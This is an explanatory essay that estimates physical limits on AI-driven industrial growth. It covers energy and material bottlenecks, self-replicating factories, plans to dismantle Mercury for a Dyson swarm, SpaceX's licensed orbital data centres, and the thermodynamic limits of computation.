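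Nobody builds electricity grids nearly that fast now. Large transformers take two to four years to arrive, and high-voltage lines take seven to ten years or more to build, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. Permits, environmental reviews and lawsuits account for some of that time, and robots would not speed those up. Binder's design avoids large transformers by using many small converters, but it still needs 1,000 kilometres of power line.

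### Running out of caesium

Binder compares the materials his design needs with the world's reserves, the deposits that companies could profitably mine today. The table gives the amount of power, calculated from his figures, at which each element would run short.

| Element | Exceeds reserves at | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium | about 60 terawatts | Panels that do without it |
| Iodine | about 70 terawatts | Extraction from seawater, at higher cost |
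| Tin | about 480 terawatts | |
| Nickel | about 540 terawatts | Poorer deposits, up to at least 1,350 terawatts |
| Copper | about 1,100 terawatts | Poorer deposits, up to about 1,700 terawatts |

Binder rounds the first two to 100 terawatts and puts tin near 1,000 terawatts. He writes that copper would become a limit only once solar panels covered most of the world's land and supplied about 6,000 terawatts. His own figures suggest that copper would become a limit sooner, since known resources of every grade would run out before panels covered a third of the land. Aluminium could replace much of the copper here too.

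Davidson and Hadshar do not expect materials to stop growth. They argue that shortages have never capped GDP growth before, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. They add that the human body is a capable machine made mostly of common elements. A reader replied that limited farmland did hold growth back for most of history. Fast growth would also make substitution harder. Starting from 20 terawatts and doubling every 16 days, energy use would reach 100 terawatts in five weeks, one petawatt in three months, and the output of solar panels covering all the world's land in four and a half months. Engineers would have weeks to replace caesium and find new sources of tin, far less time than people had for past substitutions.

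### Chips, robots and other complicated things

Even if energy capacity could double in two weeks, the rest of the economy might not keep up. In Binder's version of the US tables, which uses data from real industries, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which means doubling every five and a half months at best. Steel and machine tools then become the bottleneck.

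Binder thinks mining and smelting could speed up enough that they would not limit growth much. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which need long supply chains and advanced factories, and whose limits are hard to work out from basic physics. A commenter on Forethought's podcast similarly said that tooling and supply chains have always held manufacturing back more than design has.

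When a reader of his first post raised the issue of chips, Binder (djbinder) replied that they need only a small share of the economy's capital and that chipmakers could make up for long lead times by producing more, though he had not investigated this in detail. His reply works well for an economy that doubles once a year. If chips took three months to make, manufacturers would have to start 19 per cent more of them than they currently needed. In an economy that doubled every 16 days, they would have to start about 50 times as many as they currently needed (arithmetic). Chips would then no longer be a small part of the economy unless they also became much quicker to make.

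Some readers of Davidson and Hadshar's essay expected superintelligent AI to skip the robot stage and go straight to nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar replied that they had assumed AI no better than top human experts, and agreed that an industrial explosion might skip that stage. Binder thinks nanotechnology would still face the energy limit. If tiny machines had to store power overnight and send it across a country, they would need batteries and power lines much like those in his design, and doubling would still take weeks. If they instead did all their work where the sunlight fell, he could not rule out doubling in several days.

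## Taking Mercury apart to collect the Sun's energy

Solar panels covering all the world's land would catch only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light. Collecting the rest would take a Dyson swarm, which would need a great deal of material, preferably already in space. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) proposed getting it from Mercury. They calculated that machines powered by a growing fleet of solar collectors could take the whole planet apart in 31 years.

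The two worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and were writing about aliens, not economic growth. They wanted to show that a civilization able to collect its star's light could send probes to every galaxy within reach, using about six hours of the star's output. That would make it even more puzzling that nobody has seen any aliens. Their method, exploratory engineering, is to work out what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task they can do. They expect self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence within the next few millennia, and the 31 years start only once those machines exist.

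### From one square kilometre to a swarm

Mercury is close to the Sun, so each square metre of collector there receives about 9,000 watts, nearly seven times as much as at the Earth's distance. About 70 per cent of the planet is metal, mostly iron and iron oxides, which suits a swarm of thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half of Mercury's mass is usable. Spread over a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, that half comes to

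0.5 × (3.30 × 10²³ kg) / (4.21 × 10²² m²) = 3.92 kg per square metre,

or a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. This is more than enough, because they expect the mirrors to be films a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts.

Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.80 × 10³⁰ joules, its gravitational binding energy. The Sun emits that much in 79 minutes. For Jupiter, Dyson estimated 800 years of the Sun's output. A civilization that already had a swarm could easily supply the energy to dismantle Mercury, but it would have to start dismantling the planet before it had one.

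The seed is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. It receives 9 gigawatts of sunlight, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of this becomes useful power. A tenth of the useful power goes into throwing material off the planet, perhaps with mass drivers, which are long electromagnetic launchers. The rest goes into breaking up and processing rock, or is lost. That leaves 300 megawatts for lifting. The first kilograms need about 9 megajoules each to escape, so the seed can launch

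300 megawatts / 9 megajoules per kilogram ≈ 33 kilograms a second.

Over five years this adds up to 5.3 million tonnes, and the usable half makes about 670 square kilometres of collectors. Each batch takes five years to process and move into orbit. The collectors then beam power back to Mercury, where machines use it to launch more material.

Each square kilometre of working collectors lifts enough material every year for another 135 square kilometres, which start work after a delay of five years. The formula for construction delays given earlier, g = a × e^(−gτ), with a = 135 and τ = 5, gives a growth rate of 0.98 a year, or a doubling every eight and a half months. Readers often mistake the five years for the doubling time. If it were, the job would last 275 years, because going from one square kilometre to a complete swarm takes 55 doublings.

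The loop has to run for about 35 years before the energy spent on lifting equals Mercury's binding energy. The computer model in the paper gives 31 years and 85 days, which is close enough for such rough inputs. The last collectors would reach their orbits five years after that. The table shows how the simple version's result changes with its inputs (arithmetic).

| Change to the inputs | Doubling time once growth settles down | Time to dismantle Mercury |
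|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 months | 35 years |
| Efficiency ten times worse | 13 months | 59 years |
| Processing takes 50 years | 5 years | about 240 years |
| Both of these | 7 years | about 350 years |
| Processing takes six months | 6 weeks | 6 years |

Poor efficiency would slow the project surprisingly little, because a square kilometre of collectors would still produce many times its own area during the five-year delay. A longer delay would slow it much more. Starting with a thousand square kilometres of collectors instead of one would save only seven years.

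The swarm stays tiny for most of the time it takes to build. After 20 years it would cover 50 million square kilometres, which is about a tenth of the Earth's surface area but only a billionth of the swarm's final area. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own run, Mercury loses most of its mass in the last four years.

### Four years instead of thirty

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, thinks the work could go much faster. In an online discussion he imagined a colony of a million tonnes that doubles every month. It would grow from 10⁹ kilograms to Mercury's 10²³ in between 46 and 47 doublings, or just under four years. To show that such a rate is not absurd, he has pointed to grass, which he recalled doubling in about a month, and to car factories, which make roughly their own weight in cars every year. In another exchange he estimated six months by scaling down the paper's 31 years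 in proportion to the doubling time, but that figure is wrong because he misremembered the paper's doubling time as five years.

The four-year estimate doesn't depend on this mistake, and the energy budget allows a similar timescale. If processing and placing the collectors took 88 days, one orbit of Mercury, the swarm would double every 24 days and Mercury would be completely dismantled in about three and a half years (arithmetic).

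But the energy budget leaves out most of what would make monthly doublings hard. Mines, refineries and launchers would have to multiply as fast as the collectors, and the calculation doesn't include building them. In Binder's design for a solar economy on Earth, counting the factories lengthened the doubling time from nine days to 16. One sceptic thought there was an 80 per cent chance that known physics rules out tiny machines that replicate fast enough to build a swarm this way, though he later conceded that he had underestimated such machines. Kokotajlo noted that he was ignoring the problem of getting rid of heat.

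### A short history of machines that copy themselves

John von Neumann, whose growth model Binder uses, was also the first to work out seriously how a machine could reproduce. An old objection was that such a machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this by using the description twice. His machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts and follows the description, stored on a tape, to pick out parts and join them into a second body. It then copies the tape into the new machine without interpreting it. He later proved that the scheme works for a pattern on a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states.

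Von Neumann's proof assumed that the machine's parts were already available, so it gives no figure for the mass of the starting equipment, or seed, or for the replication time. A factory on another world would have to mine its own raw materials. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, presents a design for one on the Moon. A 100-ton seed lands and is unpacked over a year. Robots melt lunar soil into paving slabs and mine more soil for a chemical plant, which supplies the workshops. The whole factory sits under a roof of solar cells 120 metres across and uses 1.7 megawatts. It can make 100 tons of its own components each year.

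The team chose 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have landed about that much, and partly because some equipment would not work well if it were smaller. The team calculated that after 18 working years the factories could produce 4 billion tons a year, roughly the output of all human industry at the time. In the study's growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the long lunar night.

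The calculation also assumes that all the factories work together on each new copy. If one factory takes a year to build a copy, two take six months and three take four, so reaching N factories takes

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N years.

The number of factories then grows about 2.7-fold a year instead of doubling. If each factory built only a copy of itself, output after 18 working years would be 13 million tons, or 1/280 as much. NASA called the design a proof of principle and its numbers crude estimates.

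The hardest requirement is closure, the ability to make every part on the spot. Earlier studies of industry in space, which did not involve full replication, concluded that 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microchips and ball bearings. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the 1980 team aimed to make all materials and parts locally. Its design avoided the need for many exotic elements and included a seven-ton plant for making chips. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) points out that a fully closed factory is also heavier, because it needs more kinds of machine.

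Even if a self-copying factory imports only a small share of its parts, the imports add up as it multiplies. If 4 per cent of each lunar factory came from Earth, the first copy would need 4 tons of imports, but ten doublings would need a total of about 4,100 tons. For Mercury, imports equal to even a billionth of the planet's mass would come to 330 billion tonnes, so a swarm on that scale is possible only if the machines can make practically everything themselves.

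Robert Freitas, who helped to edit the 1980 study, had also designed a self-reproducing starship. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes a ship that lands a 443-ton seed on a moon of a giant planet, where the seed grows into a factory that launches one new ship every 500 years. Each ship needs ten million tonnes of fusion fuel, which the machines extract from the planet's atmosphere. Armstrong and Sandberg blame the slow replication largely on collecting this fuel.

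More recent proposals try to avoid landing a complete factory. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with 7.7 tonnes of machines that cannot copy themselves. These would build a cruder second generation, with technology roughly at the level of the 1700s, and each later generation would improve on the last until the sixth could make everything. People on Earth would operate the robots at first. If each generation lasted two years, the industry could reach full closure after landings of only 12 to 41 tonnes.

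The time one generation of machines takes to build the next depends on the machines' mass divided by how fast they make parts. Metzger and colleagues assume 3D printers that make half a kilogram an hour. Commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At those speeds a generation could take as long as ten years, so the plan might need to rely on casting parts in moulds. Chips are again the hardest thing to make locally, and they come from Earth until the fifth generation. If they always had to come from Earth, launching them would become prohibitively expensive within a few decades.

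| Proposal | Seed | Time to replicate |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's starship | 443 tonnes | 500 years |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tons | 1 working year, after a year of setting up |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes, then further deliveries | 2 years per generation |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm | 1 square kilometre of panels, plus mining and launching machinery | 5-year delay, 8.5-month doublings |

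*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes a factory that makes almost all its own parts with some human direction, and judges the usefulness of such a system by its seed mass and doubling time. With a doubling time under a year, it could become a large colony within two decades. None of these designs has been built. Armstrong and Sandberg cite NASA's 1980 lunar factory design to support their assumption that people will be able to automate the building of new factories, and they expect future generations to improve on it. That expectation is reasonable over millennia, but it is weak evidence about what will be possible in the next few decades.

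### The planet would melt

In the simple version of the calculation, only 0.4 per cent of the collectors are working when the last of Mercury leaves the surface, near the end of the 31 years, because nearly all the material is still being processed. Those collectors would still be sending 5.6 × 10²³ watts to the planet. To radiate that much heat, Mercury's surface would have to be at about 19,000 K, more than three times as hot as the surface of the Sun.

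*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a post on the Quantum Milkman blog, calculates how this affects the schedule. A planet can radiate heat at a rate of σAT⁴, where A is its surface area and T is its surface temperature, so the highest temperature the machinery can survive limits how fast it can work. The post generously assumes that the heat produced only equals the energy used for lifting. The table uses the post's method and adds the paper's own assumption that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting and the rest becomes heat on the planet (arithmetic).

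| Surface temperature | What happens there | Time if half the energy lifts material | Time if a tenth does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Rock and iron stay solid | 14,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K | Most of the planet's materials melt | 850 years | 7,700 years |
| 3,000 K | Most of them boil | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant known material melts | 53 years | 480 years |

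The table does not account for the planet shrinking, which would reduce both the surface that sheds heat and the energy still needed. Even so, the paper's method clearly could not dismantle all of Mercury in 31 years. Refrigerators would not help, because their hot side would melt too. Pumping the heat underground would not help either, because at full solar power the entire planet would melt within hours.

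The second law of thermodynamics does not rule out concentrating so much solar power on Mercury, though some critics have claimed it does. Mirrors and lenses alone cannot make anything hotter than the Sun's surface, but the collectors would avoid that limit by turning sunlight into electricity first and shedding waste heat in their own orbits. The difficulty is handling the energy once it reaches Mercury.

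The best solution is to use less of the planet. Removing a small fraction α of a uniform sphere takes about 5α/3 of its binding energy. Collectors a hundredth as heavy as those in the paper would be like iron foil 0.005 mm thick, and lifting their material would take 1.7 per cent of the binding energy. At 2,000 K, that cuts the time from 850 years to 14, or from 7,700 years to about 130. Finishing the build in decades therefore looks possible again, if collectors that thin can hold their shape and last.

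Asteroids are another source of material. They are cold and spread out, so machines working on many of them at once could shed heat more easily. The whole asteroid belt has less than 1 per cent of Mercury's mass, but that is enough to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance with collectors weighing 57 grams per square metre. Sandberg now prefers very light foil collectors, and says he would need only the biggest asteroids and could leave Mercury alone.

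### Transport, rare elements and repairs

Using asteroids would also take longer. By Kepler's laws, the most fuel-efficient path from the middle of the belt to Mercury's orbit takes about a year. Collectors could stay in the belt instead, but sunlight is so much weaker there that they would need about 50 times the area to produce the same power. On Mercury, five years is a generous allowance for processing and placing each collector, but doubling times of a few weeks would require collectors to start working within a few months of launch.

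Rare elements could be a tighter limit than iron. Each collector needs steering and electronics. Someone who has rebuilt the paper's model suspects the bottleneck would be a scarce material for onboard computers, or argon for ion thrusters, which push a spacecraft by firing out charged atoms. Caesium for Binder's panels would run short even on Earth. Simple mirrors and heat engines would avoid some of these problems, which may be another reason to prefer them to solar cells.

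A finished swarm would also need constant maintenance. Project Dyson (2026) describes work by the astronomer Brian Lacki on how collectors collide and their fragments hit others. He expects most swarms to be destroyed within a few million years if nobody maintains them, though the time ranges from four months around a small red dwarf to 5.3 billion years around a red giant. Arranging collectors in separate rings helps delay collisions. The need for maintenance would not prevent construction, and a civilization with the Sun's whole output would presumably have enough energy to meet it.

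Sandberg worries more about organizing the work than about heat. A person or an AI would have to decide how many of each type of machine to build at every stage. Binder's imaginary planner solves this kind of problem with data on what existing industries need, but no such data exist for industry on Mercury.

### The estimate nobody has made

*The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from Epoch AI, considers how long the technology would take to develop, which Armstrong and Sandberg left out. The researcher Ajeya Cotra expects a large population of superhuman AIs to invent things like near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI objects that hardly anyone has estimated how hard such technologies would be to develop.

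Epoch AI proposes picking a technology, defining it precisely, stating what the AIs can do, and then estimating how long they would need to develop it. For instance, one might assume that each AI can replace a remote worker and needs one high-end chip to run, then specify how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. Epoch AI knows of only one public example of such an estimate, Binder's two-week solar economy. It considers GDP growth a poor guide to when any particular technology will arrive, and fruit fly doubling times weak evidence about machines.

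Epoch AI defends such exercises against the objection that they are too speculative to be useful by citing two successful predictions. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach space, 41 years before one did, and Arthur C. Clarke anticipated communications satellites by about 19 years. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes. Even these are little evidence of how soon a technology will arrive, because Tsiolkovsky's equation showed that a rocket could reach space but not how long it would take to build one.

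To predict what a superintelligence could do, Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AIs that match the best human experts. If they could develop a technology within a few years, a superintelligence could too. However, a failure by expert-level AIs would not prove that a superintelligence would fail.

Using the method on Mercury would first require a set of machines that can make all their own parts, including chips, which is also the lunar factory's unsolved problem. It would then require a launcher that works on very hot ground and collectors thin enough to leave most of the planet intact. AIs could do much of the design work in simulation, perhaps very quickly, but they would have to test the machines on Mercury, and the simplest direct route there from Earth takes about three and a half months. Known physics does not rule out building a swarm in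 a few decades, or even a few years if its collectors are light enough. But nobody has yet designed the machines in enough detail to estimate how long AI would need before it could start building.

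## SpaceX's plan for data centres in orbit

On 30 January 2026, the rocket company SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites, for permission to launch up to a million satellites as AI data centres in orbit. SpaceX called the network the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses its star's full power, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Nobody has started building a swarm around the Sun to collect that power.

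The satellites would carry AI chips and run them on sunlight. Advanced Television's *SpaceX wants 1m extra satellites* quotes SpaceX's calculation that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts a year. The IEA expects all the data centres on Earth to draw about that much in 2030.

SpaceX is counting on Starship, its large reusable rocket, to launch the satellites. According to Space Connect, the company thinks Starship could eventually carry 200 tonnes and fly every hour. Launching a million tonnes a year would take 5,000 such flights. SpaceX also sees a way to launch a terawatt of computing a year from Earth. At the same weight per watt, that would take a flight every ten and a half minutes.

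### A licence with conditions

The FCC approved the network, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive its deployment deadlines, but the FCC set some anyway. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) lists them as one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. If SpaceX misses a deadline, it loses the authorisation. It hopes to launch the first satellite in the third quarter of 2027, according to Michael Wall's *Green light for Starmind* (2026).

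The FCC has accepted SpaceX's debris-avoidance plan only for satellites below 600 kilometres. IBTimes UK reports that the company must file a final plan before it deploys any satellite higher up. According to *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, the condition is narrower, covering only satellites that SpaceX does not intend to burn up in the atmosphere. The difference matters because all 998,240 satellites in the sample layout in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) are between 686 and 1,002 kilometres up. If IBTimes UK is right, SpaceX cannot yet deploy any of them.

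The licence is also small compared with SpaceX's ambitions. Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan* reports that each satellite would have 120 kilowatts of computing, so a million would have 120 gigawatts. SpaceX would finish the constellation in 14 months if it launched 100 gigawatts a year, and would need a new licence of the same size every six weeks if it launched a terawatt a year.

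### Sunlight and cooling

A solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). Such an orbit passes close to the poles and follows the line between day and night, so the satellite is almost always in sunlight. Only half the satellites in SpaceX's layout have near-polar orbits. The rest stay within about 30 degrees of the equator and would spend between a fifth and just over a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow (arithmetic).

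A satellite, like the Earth, can lose heat only by radiating it. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a flat panel with two faces at temperature T sheds

2εσT⁴ − (heat absorbed from the Sun and the Earth)

watts per square metre, where ε measures how well the surface radiates. Forethought uses white paint with an ε of 0.92. At 20 °C the panel radiates 770 watts per square metre and absorbs 137, leaving 633. Getting rid of one megawatt would therefore take

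1,000,000 / 633 ≈ 1,580 square metres,

or a square 40 metres on each side.

This is slightly too low. A surface that radiates infrared well also absorbs it well, but Forethought's formula assumes that the panel absorbs only 9 per cent of the infrared reaching it from the Earth. If it absorbs 92 per cent instead, radiating one megawatt of heat requires about 1,710 square metres of panel at 20 °C, 1,220 at 40 °C and 910 at 60 °C. Forethought puts the practical limit for the coolant at 40 to 60 °C, because the chips have to stay below about 85 °C.

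SpaceX's design fits these figures. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes 110 square metres of double-sided radiator on each satellite, edge-on to the Sun. Each satellite would have 120 kilowatts of computing, so this is about 920 square metres per megawatt, and the radiators would run at around 50 °C. The solar panels would be much larger, at about 5,100 square metres per megawatt if they performed like those on SpaceX's newest Starlink communications satellites. Cooling therefore looks manageable, although nobody has flown radiators as light as the ones Forethought has in mind.

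### How much a tonne can power

The figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne is harder to believe. It allows 10 kilograms of satellite for each kilowatt. On Forethought's numbers, Starlink's panels weigh 11 kilograms per kilowatt, which exceeds the limit even without radiators or chips. The lightest panels and radiators that Forethought considers weigh about 8 kilograms per kilowatt together, leaving 2 kilograms for the chips, structure, batteries, shielding and thrusters. Solar cells also lose power as they age, and making the panels big enough to deliver a full kilowatt after five years would add more than the remaining 2 kilograms.

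Forethought estimates that 145 Starship launches a year, the most that US site approvals now allow, would put about half a gigawatt of data centres into orbit. If each flight carries 150 tonnes, that is 23 kilowatts per tonne. At that ratio, the million tonnes a year in SpaceX's plan would add 23 gigawatts instead of the planned 100.

### What a gigawatt costs

Forethought compares the cost of a gigawatt of computing over five years. In every case, the computing hardware accounts for $25.6 billion of the total.

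| Where and how | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| On Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| On Earth, solar panels with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| On Earth, solar panels and batteries only | $42.5 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter servers. Launch now costs about $1,500 per kilogram. Forethought estimates that Starship would bring this down to about $475 if SpaceX threw away the whole rocket after each flight, $93 if each half of the rocket flew ten times, and $51 if each half flew 25 times. When Forethought published its analysis in May 2026, SpaceX had caught and reused a booster, the rocket's lower half, but had never recovered the upper half for reuse. The Los Angeles Times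 reported that by late November SpaceX had caught an upper half with the mechanical arms at its Texas launch site, a day after the booster exploded.

Computing hardware accounts for two-thirds of the cost of a data centre on the grid, so even free power and free launches would save SpaceX at most a third of that cost. Adding 100 gigawatts a year would require about $2.6 trillion of computing hardware each year, several times what the largest technology companies now invest. Forethought expects chip production to become the bottleneck before launches do.

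SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, is less optimistic. According to Semafor's *The case for space data centers* (2026), it estimates that computing in orbit now costs roughly four times as much as on the ground, and that the gap will shrink to about 30 per cent by the early 2030s. It still thinks companies might have to build in space if demand soared and public opposition blocked building on Earth.

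Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, predicted in October 2025 that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). However, SpaceX has warned investors that orbital computing is unproven and may never be commercially viable (Via Satellite, 2026). Assuming no transformative AI, Forethought thinks orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030 but could receive much of the new capacity in the 2030s.

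### Repairs and radiation

Broken chips in orbit can't be replaced as they are on the ground, so the panels and radiators that served them go to waste. Forethought assumes that 9 per cent of chips fail each year, which means 38 per cent have failed after five years. It bases this on a cluster of 16,384 chips at Meta that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. If every failure had permanently disabled a chip, the yearly rate would be 17 per cent and the loss over five years about 60 per cent. Most failures are presumably less serious, but nobody knows the rate in orbit.

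Radiation gradually damages chips and also flips bits in their memory. Google tested whether one of its AI chips could tolerate the radiation on a satellite at 550 kilometres, where a shielded chip would receive about 750 rads over five years. The memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rads, and nothing failed permanently up to 15,000. Forethought finds this reassuring for orbits of 500 to 600 kilometres, but half of the satellites in SpaceX's layout are above 940 kilometres. Forethought expects even shielded chips to start degrading within one or two years at 800 to 1,000 kilometres. Thicker shielding would help and costs little compared with the chips, but it would make the satellites heavier.

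Training a large model in orbit would also be difficult, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange data at rates far beyond those of today's laser links between satellites. Running a finished model suits orbit better, because a single satellite can handle a request by itself.

### Dead satellites at 1,000 kilometres

SpaceX argues that its satellites would occupy only 0.005 per cent of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometres. This figure is a poor measure of collision risk, because satellites move at more than seven kilometres a second and a dead one does not stay in its assigned orbit.

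In March 2026 SpaceX had more than 10,000 satellites in orbit and reported that only one was inactive. However, most of its experience comes from around 550 kilometres, where the thin upper atmosphere drags a dead satellite down within a few years. Near 1,000 kilometres a dead satellite can stay up for centuries, so failed satellites would accumulate. Each collision would produce fragments that could cause more collisions, a chain reaction known as Kessler syndrome. Forethought doubts that this will stop orbital data centres but expects them to need better traffic management and eventually a way to clear debris.

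If each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX would have to retire 200,000 a year from a constellation of a million, or about 550 a day. Burning them up would leave aluminium oxide in the upper atmosphere, which might harm the ozone layer. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of data centres in orbit would produce 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide as the large constellations currently planned. SpaceX wanted the option of sending some old satellites into orbit around the Sun or into higher orbits around the Earth, but the FCC has put off deciding whether to allow this.

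### Other companies' trials

Several other companies have similar plans. Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 satellites and the start-up Starcloud up to 88,000, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). In June 2026 Orbital, a five-month-old start-up that had raised $5 million, applied to launch up to 100,000 satellites with about 10 gigawatts of computing (Broadband Breakfast, *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation*, 2026).

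The systems launched so far are much smaller. Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with a single Nvidia chip in 2025, and a Chinese network of 12 satellites has run one of Alibaba's language models. Tom's Hardware reports that Google launched a test satellite in October 2026 with four of its own AI chips and one kilowatt of solar power. Going from one kilowatt to 100 gigawatts would take nearly 27 doublings.

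### From 100 gigawatts to the Sun's output

Reaching the Sun's whole output from 100 gigawatts would take another 52 doublings. Starting from today's energy use, it would take 44, because humanity already uses 200 times as much power as 100 gigawatts.

Launching the same tonnage every year would provide few of those doublings. If satellites last five years and 100 gigawatts are launched each year, the fleet stops growing at 500 gigawatts, because every launch after that replaces old satellites. Launching a terawatt a year leads to a fleet of five terawatts, which is still 46 doublings short.

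To keep doubling the fleet, SpaceX would have to keep doubling its launches. After 21 doublings from 100 gigawatts, the satellites would use as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. Even at 100 kilowatts per tonne, replacing a fifth of them every year would take 55 Starship flights a second. Each flight burns about 4,500 tonnes of propellant. If a fifth of that is methane, the launches would release about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ watts of heat, enough to warm the Earth by more than one degree (arithmetic). Putting the computers in space would therefore not avoid the waste-heat limit if people still built the satellites on the ground.

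Low orbits would run out of sunlight at about the same point. Only around 300,000 terawatts pass within 2,000 kilometres of the Earth's surface, so the last 30 doublings would need collectors in orbit around the Sun. At SpaceX's power per tonne, and with panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity, capturing the Sun's whole output would take more than twice the mass of Mercury. The collectors would have to be far lighter and made of material from asteroids or a small planet, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's proposal.

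The panels, radiators and frames are the obvious parts to make in space first, because they are heavy and fairly simple. But the mass of imported parts would still add up, as it does for the lunar factory. If 1 per cent of each satellite's mass still came from Earth, the same number of launches would support a fleet only 100 times as large, which is between six and seven doublings. Completing all 52 doublings would require making the chips in space too. Starship could help start such an industry, since NASA's 100-ton lunar seed weighs less than one planned payload, though the ship would have to refuel in orbit to reach the Moon.

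## How much computation the Sun could power

A finished swarm around the Sun would probably use much of its energy for computing. If its computers reached the efficiency limit for ordinary computing at room temperature, the Sun's whole output would power about 10⁴⁶ operations a second. By a common estimate of the human brain's computing power, that equals 10³¹ brains, or more than 10²¹ for every person now alive.

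### The heat from erasing a bit

To erase a bit, a computer sets it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states of the memory become one. This lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of how many states a system could be in, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much. Adding entropy ΔS to surroundings at temperature T takes TΔS of heat, so erasing one bit releases at least

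E = kT ln 2.

The Landauer limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At 300 K it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

AI chips mostly add and multiply. Each such operation takes in two numbers and gives out one, so with 8-bit numbers it loses 8 bits. Davidson and colleagues round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. The allowance is small, because an ordinary multiplying circuit has dozens of logic gates or more and many of them lose information. Multiplying by the Sun's output gives

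3.8 × 10²⁶ watts × 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule ≈ 10⁴⁶ operations a second.

Nearly all of today's chips use CMOS, a silicon technology that cannot get close to this. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that CMOS could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, roughly 200 times what processors achieved at the time. The estimate is meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. Closing the remaining gap, a factor of about 6,000, would require a different kind of hardware.

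| Computers using the Sun's whole output | Operations per joule | Operations per second | Human brains, at 10¹⁵ operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's AI chips | 10¹³ | 4 × 10³⁹ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| The best possible CMOS chips | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁴² | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Landauer limit at room temperature | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 10⁴⁶ | 10³¹ |

The last column relies on Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate of the brain's computation, so the number of brains could be a hundred times higher or lower. The column also assumes software as efficient as the brain's. A living brain runs on about 20 watts, so the Sun could power 2 × 10²⁵ of them, more than today's chips could match with the same power.

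### Larger, colder swarms

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so colder computers can do more computation per joule. But they must shed the Sun's entire output as heat, and cold surfaces radiate slowly. At 300 K the swarm would need about 8 × 10²³ square metres of radiating surface, 20 times the area of a sphere with the radius of Mercury's orbit. Halving the temperature would double the computation but require 16 times the surface area.

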